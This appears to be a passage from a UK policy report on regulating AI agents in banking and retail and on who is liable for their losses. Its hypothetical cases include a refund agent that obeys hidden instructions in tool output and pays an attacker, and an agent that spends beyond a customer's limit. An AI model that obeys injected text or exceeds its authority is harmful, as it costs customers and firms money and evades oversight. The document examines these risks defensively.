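- The agent can move money only between accounts that the customer holds at the bank.
- It can move no more than £1,000 a day for each customer.
- It must leave enough for all bills due in the next 14 days, plus a reserve that the customer chooses.
- It cannot use accounts that charge for withdrawals or delay them.

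With these limits, the agent would take four days to move the £3,400. The first limit also protects against prompt injection. Anyone who sends the customer a penny can write a payment reference, which the agent may later read. If the reference contains a hidden instruction, the agent could at worst move money to the wrong one of the customer's own accounts.

The limits for each customer do not prevent a fault that affects every customer. If 200,000 people used the agent, it could move up to £200 million in a day. The bank should therefore monitor how many customers reverse a transfer, and software should pause all transfers if that number rises well above normal. Moving money unsupervised goes well beyond the low-risk tasks that the security agencies recommend for agents, so the bank would depend heavily on these controls.

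Before launch, the bank could test the agent on a year of past transactions, without making any real transfers, and count how many customers it would have left short of money. If the overall rate were 0.5%, it might be 0.1% among the nine in ten customers who have a regular salary and 4.1% among the one in ten whose income varies. The bank could give the second group a larger reserve or ask them to approve each transfer. It would also have to simulate hostile payment references and a supplier's failure, because past data can't show how the agent would handle them.

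Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the customer has consented to it or to a series of payments that includes it. A customer could therefore give the agent standing permission. The bank should explain in plain terms what money the agent may move and when, let the customer choose the reserve, and make it easy to stop the agent at any time.

The Consumer Duty also requires the bank to communicate in a way that customers can understand. The bank could test this by asking 500 customers what would happen if an unexpected £900 bill arrived. If 150 wrongly thought the agent would bring the money back automatically, the bank should rewrite its explanation or add that feature before launch. The bank would not discover this misunderstanding from a record that all 500 had ticked a box.

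**Evidence of outcomes.** On 27 July the FCA published a review of how firms monitor outcomes under the Duty. It examined their strategy, use of data and testing, and governance, according to CMS's *FCA Review*. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reported that smaller firms may use a focused set of indicators if they can show how they find and deal with harm.

The bank could offer the agent to 10,000 randomly chosen applicants and ask another 10,000 to wait six months. Suppose those with the agent earned an average of £40 more interest, but 260 of them missed a payment, compared with 200 of those who waited. The agent would appear to be a success if the bank looked only at interest, but it probably caused about 60 people to miss a payment. Without the comparison group, the bank could not tell these missed payments from the ones that would have happened anyway. It should find out who was most affected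 and change the limits before it offers the agent to more people.

The results should also cover the rates customers receive. The Duty does not generally require a bank to move savings to a competitor. But if its agent put savings only in the bank's own account at 2% while other banks paid 4%, the bank could not fairly advertise that the agent finds the best rate.

### Are the existing rules enough?

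The FCA has argued that existing rules are adequate. In evidence to the Treasury Committee, it described its approach as technology-neutral and focused on outcomes, according to the law firm BCLP. A customer left unable to pay the rent suffers the same harm whether an employee, a simple program or an AI agent moved the money, and the Consumer Duty applies in all three cases. Rules written for a particular kind of agent could also go out of date within months.

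Mills broadly agrees. No firm that contributed to the review argued for changing the senior managers regime, and firms mostly wanted to know how to apply the existing rules. But firms have an interest in avoiding new obligations, so their agreement is not strong evidence that customers are well protected. The October survey better supports waiting, since very few firms have given agents broad autonomy. This limited use also means that the rules have had little testing in the cases where critics expect them to work poorly.

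Critics begin with the case where nobody reviews an agent's decisions. The law firm TLT says it becomes harder to tell who is responsible as AI moves from helping people to acting for them. Freshfields (2026) says Mills expects several regimes to come under increasing pressure, including the senior managers regime and the Consumer Duty. Addleshaw Goddard says the FCA and the PRA do not yet fully coordinate their supervision of model risk and resilience. Deloitte quotes the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, as saying that "technology is moving much faster" than regulatory paradigms.

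The senior managers regime can still work without human review of each decision. A manager already answers for thousands of decisions made by staff, and can take reasonable steps with an agent by setting limits, demanding tests, watching the results and being ready to stop it. It is less clear how much a manager must know about a supplier's model that the bank cannot inspect and that may change without much warning. If most firms rely on suppliers' assurances, a manager could claim to have done the same, but the FCA could reply that the whole industry was doing too little. Until the FCA settles a case like this or issues clear guidance, managers can't be sure what the standard is. They can make this uncertainty matter less by enforcing limits outside the model, as the bank does with its savings agent.

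The rules are weaker when a problem involves many firms. Suppose 200,000 customers each had £3,400 with one bank and used agents that could move their savings. If a competitor raised its rate slightly, £680 million could leave the bank in an afternoon, even though each agent had served its customer well and no manager had failed to take reasonable steps. Mills thinks such constant movement is possible if enough people delegate their finances, and regards risks across the system as the most significant change for the FCA to monitor. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned in November that autonomous AI could increase market volatility and pressure on liquidity, the cash firms have available to meet withdrawals and other payments.

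Limits on one bank's agent can't fully address that risk, because the bank does not know how its competitors' agents will react. Regulators can collect data from all the banks and run joint tests. The Bank of England will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 operational resilience stress test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). But the test covers cyber attacks and the disruption they cause, so it is unlikely to show what would happen if every savings agent moved its customers' money on the same day.

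## Who is liable when an agent causes loss

A regulator can fine a bank or retailer over its agent without compensating the people who lost money. The CMA and the FCA can sometimes order a firm to compensate customers, and data protection law lets people claim for harm caused by a breach. Otherwise, people who lost money must rely on contract or negligence law, most of which is much older than AI.

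Courts have had few chances to apply that law to agents, so the main sources are two papers on the law of England and Wales. The High Court's 2025 ruling in *Ayinde v Haringey* concerned lawyers who had cited non-existent cases, not a claim over an agent's mistake. One of the two papers, the Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), raises questions without proposing reforms. An AI system has no legal personality, so a claimant can't sue it and must find a responsible person or company. The commission's main concern is "liability gaps", where no one is legally responsible.

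*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, concludes that existing law can deal with harm nobody intended. They wrote it for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an industry-led group with government backing, and the final version came out in July 2026. It is not binding, but Mills & Reeve expects it to influence judges (*FutureProof*, 2026).

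### Promises an agent makes

Suppose the refund agent misreads a discount code and agrees to sell a £900 television for £90. Lawyers disagree about how such an agreement could bind the retailer. Pinsent Masons relies on the law of agency, under which a contract binds a business only if its agent had authority or appeared to have it. Cripps' *Artificial acceptance* argues that software is an instrument, not a legal agent, and that whoever uses it accepts the risk. Lewis Silkin's *The rise of AI agents* (2025) considers a third possibility, that the company providing the tool is the legal agent, as long as its terms make its authority clear. The UKJT's statement does not cover how AI systems form contracts.

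The choice of theory matters most when an agent exceeds its instructions. If a customer tells a personal AI agent to spend up to £500 and it agrees to pay £900, Cripps' view suggests the customer must pay. Under agency law, the retailer would have to show that the customer had made the agent appear authorised to spend that much.

A seller can sometimes escape a contract if the buyer knew the price was a mistake. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a Singapore court considered trades that software had made at about 250 times the market price. It asked what the programmer had known or believed when writing the software, and held that the exchange could not reverse the trades. That test is hard to apply to a language model, because nobody writes its replies in advance. Browne Jacobson's *The impact of agentic AI on English contract law* says the rules on mistake need rethinking for agents that malfunction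 or are manipulated. A retailer can avoid most of these disputes by setting a minimum price in its checkout software.

Scots law differs from English law on gifts and goodwill gestures. An English contract normally requires each side to give something in return (consideration), but Lexis+ notes that a Scottish one does not. If the agent promises an unhappy customer a free £50 voucher, a customer in Glasgow may be able to enforce the promise when one in Leeds could not.

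### False statements

The best-known case about a chatbot's false statement is Canadian and does not bind UK courts. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying a ticket. Another page on the airline's website said he couldn't. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 plus interest and fees.

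An English court would probably reach a similar result. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports the UKJT's view that a court is likely to treat a chatbot's statement as the company's own if the company presents the chatbot as having its authority. *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) advises companies to warn users clearly that nobody has reviewed the output, which may reduce the risk. Such a warning suits a general research assistant better than a refund agent, because a retailer that uses an agent to decide claims can hardly tell customers to ignore its decisions.

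If a false statement persuades someone to buy, the Misrepresentation Act 1967 makes the business that sold to them in England and Wales liable unless it proves it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. Young (2026) points out in *When chatbots mislead* that the traditional rules depend on human intention and agency. If an agent made the statement, perhaps nobody at the business read or believed it, so the best evidence for the business would probably be tests showing that the agent usually answered such questions correctly. Fraud is harder to prove because the claimant must show that a person knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true.

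### Reasonable care when controls are new

In negligence, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable kind of loss. An employer can be liable for a careless employee even if it did nothing wrong itself. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, explains that this vicarious liability can't apply to an AI system, because it is not a legal person. The CMA holds a business responsible for its agent as if the agent were an employee, but negligence law does not. The claimant therefore has to show that a person or company was careless, for example in choosing or supervising the agent. A few organisations owe duties they can't delegate, so an NHS trust may be liable for a faulty diagnostic tool even if it took every reasonable step.

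Courts are also reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss. They usually do so only if the defendant had taken on responsibility for protecting the claimant from it.

A defendant might argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. The Law Commission considers this argument using the example of a household robot that passes every safety test and then injures an infant for unknown reasons. Even a very small risk can be foreseeable, and the exact way the injury happens does not have to be. The robot's makers have a better defence if they can show that they took all reasonable precautions. A retailer would struggle to argue that prompt injection was unforeseeable after years of public warnings, so a dispute would probably depend on whether its precautions were reasonable.

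The UKJT calls industry guidance a "useful yardstick", alongside expert evidence, for judging whether a defendant took reasonable care (quoted in Mandagere, 2026, *You could be liable for not using AI*). The court may ask how the defendant chose and tested the model, and whether it was reasonable to use AI at all.

Like the 2025 code, the NCSC's advice could therefore influence the standard of care without setting it. Specific advice that is easy to follow should carry the most weight, and vague or interim advice less. For example, a developer might need only a few days to build software that sends refunds only to the original card, so a retailer without it would have little excuse. A defendant could point out that many organisations use agents for more than low-risk tasks, but following common practice is not a complete defence, because a court can find that a whole industry was careless.

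### One loss and four companies

Suppose the retailer rents its refund agent from a vendor for £24,000 a year. The vendor uses a large AI company's model and a parcel-tracking tool from a small software firm. One Friday an attacker breaks into the tracking firm's systems and adds hidden instructions for agents to pay refunds into a new account to its delivery reports. By Monday the agent has sent the attacker £60,000 that the retailer owed to 200 customers. The investigation costs another £20,000.

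The customers have the simplest claim. The retailer owed them refunds, and paying the attacker does not settle that debt. The customers don't have to prove that anyone was negligent or find out how the agent works. The retailer has to pay the £60,000 again and try to recover its £80,000 loss from someone else, such as the attacker, if it can find them.

| Company | Whom it blames | Weakness in its position |
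|---|---|---|
| Retailer | The vendor, whose agent obeyed a delivery report | Its payment software allowed refunds to a new account |
| Agent vendor | The tracking firm for the break-in, and the retailer for its payment software | It chose the tool and never tested the agent with hostile reports |
| Tracking firm | The vendor, for letting a report influence payments | It had known about the security flaw for ten days |
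| Model developer | The vendor, for ignoring warnings about prompt injection | Its model followed the hidden text |

The retailer's best claim is against the vendor, because they have a contract. If the vendor promised to test the agent against prompt injection, the retailer only has to prove that the vendor didn't do so. If the vendor promised only to use reasonable skill and care, the argument about guidance would arise again. If the retailer had connected the tracking tool itself, the vendor could argue that it was never responsible for the tool.

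The retailer has no contract with the tracking firm, so it would have to show that the firm took on responsibility for the retailer's financial losses. The UKJT thinks a developer may be more likely to owe a duty of care if it has issued updates to deal with risks. A&O Shearman finds this surprising, since it seems to penalise developers for being careful, but notes that withholding updates would make harm and claims more likely.

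A claim against the model developer would be even harder. The UKJT considers it unlikely that the developer of a general-purpose model owes a duty for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. It accepts that a developer could be liable for creating a "source of danger" by releasing a model without suitable safeguards, but expects such cases to be rare. It compares the developer to a knife manufacturer. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because misuse of a model could do far more widespread damage.

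A company that has compensated someone can sometimes claim a contribution from others under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. An NHS trust might use the Act against the developer of a faulty diagnostic tool. It would probably not help the retailer recover the refunds, because it requires the other company to be liable to the same person for the same damage, and only the retailer owed the customers that money.

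### What liability caps do

Technology contracts often limit a supplier's liability to the fees paid over 12 months. Suppose the vendor's contract with the retailer has this limit, as does the tracking firm's £1,200-a-year contract with the vendor. Suppose also that a court finds that the vendor and the tracking firm broke their contracts but the model developer did not.

| Company | Loss or payment | Recovers | Final cost |
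|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | £80,000 | £24,000 | £56,000 |
| Agent vendor | £24,000 | £1,200 | £22,800 |
| Tracking firm | £1,200 | £0 | £1,200 |
| Model developer | £0 | £0 | £0 |

The tracking firm, where the break-in happened, bears 1.5% of the loss. If the retailer had negotiated a cap of £80,000, the vendor would have borne £78,800, more than three years' fees. A&O Shearman calls the vendor's position the "squeezed middle". CMS's *UKJT consultation* advises companies to align their warranties, indemnities and caps across the whole supply chain, which is easier for those with bargaining power.

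The retailer's own carelessness might not change how much it recovers. A court can reduce damages if the claimant was partly at fault, though in contract cases only for some kinds of breach. If the court halved the retailer's claim to £40,000 before applying the cap, the retailer would still receive £24,000.

Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a court can reject an unreasonable liability cap in a supplier's standard terms. The retailer could then claim its full loss. But courts often uphold caps between businesses, and the Act's protection generally doesn't apply if English law governs the contract only because the parties chose it, as may happen with an overseas supplier. The retailer can't limit its own liability to customers in the same way, because consumer law stops it from excluding their statutory rights.

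Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) observes that many contracts also make the customer responsible for obeying the law, although the supplier largely controls how the agent behaves. The Joint Committee on Human Rights argues that responsibility should lie with those best able to prevent harm. In this example, it is hard to say who that is, because the tracking firm could have fixed the flaw and the retailer could have blocked the payments with one rule.

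### Logs and layers as evidence

The retailer has to prove that the vendor's failure probably caused the loss. The evidence will come from several companies.

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| The tracking tool's exact output | The hidden text came from the tracking firm |
| The full prompt and the model's requests | The agent changed the payment details after reading that text |
| The history of the payment software's settings | Who allowed refunds to new accounts, and when |
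| The vendor's test reports | Whether it tested the agent with hostile tool output |
| Alerts and staff responses | How much of the loss the retailer could have prevented |

The vendor probably holds the prompts, so the contract should give the retailer a right to them. Missing records can count against whoever should have kept them. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), where an employer had failed to measure noise levels, the Court of Appeal said judges should view a claimant's evidence generously when the defendant's breach has made proof difficult. The UKJT suggests courts could take the same approach when AI records are missing.

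Experts could also replay the attack on a copy of the agent. Suppose the vendor had promised that the software would mark tool output as untrusted, but it did not. If the attack succeeds in 90 of 100 replays without marking and in 30 of 100 with it, marking would have stopped about two-thirds of the successful attacks ((90 − 30) ÷ 90), so its absence probably caused the loss. If 60 attacks still succeeded with marking, the share would be one-third and this argument would probably fail. A court would not apply the arithmetic mechanically, but it can be hard to prove that a missing filter caused a loss when the filter would have been only partly effective.

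The missing rule in the payment software is easier to assess. If refunds could go only to the original card, no replay would succeed. That helps the vendor because it shows the retailer could have prevented the loss.

Replays require the same version of the model, which the developer may withdraw. The retailer must also keep its records for years, since most contract claims expire after six years in England and Wales and five in Scotland. Data protection law still limits what it can keep, so it should remove customer details that aren't needed as evidence.

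### Product liability and reform

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products that cause injury or certain damage to private property, and claimants don't have to prove carelessness. But it probably doesn't cover software supplied on its own, or the retailer's lost money at all. The Law Gazette reported that Matthew Lavy, who led the UKJT's drafting team, acknowledged a possible gap where an agent causes harm even though deploying it was reasonable. He thought the difficulty of proving causation was more theoretical than real, because courts have found ways round it in cases such as those involving mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Courts have not yet extended that approach beyond personal injury.

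The Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation, which runs from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, proposes that product liability should cover software and AI systems, however companies supply them. In cases that are exceptionally hard to prove, courts could presume a defect unless the producer showed otherwise. The proposals would also cover destroyed or corrupted data, so a consumer might claim if a personal agent deleted their family photographs. The commission expects to make final recommendations in late 2027. CMS's *Product Liability reform* notes that Northern Ireland is due to adopt the EU's new product liability rules by 9 December 2026. Those rules cover software and defects caused by missing security updates.

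The commission's main proposals would not help the retailer recover its £80,000, because they don't cover a business's purely financial losses. The October Budget may lead to broader changes. Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, reports that the government will consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches. The government has not said whether it wants to let victims sue, place new duties on suppliers, or both. MPs have called for the NCSC's voluntary code on software security to become binding, while the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, has argued that shifting liability to suppliers would stifle innovation.
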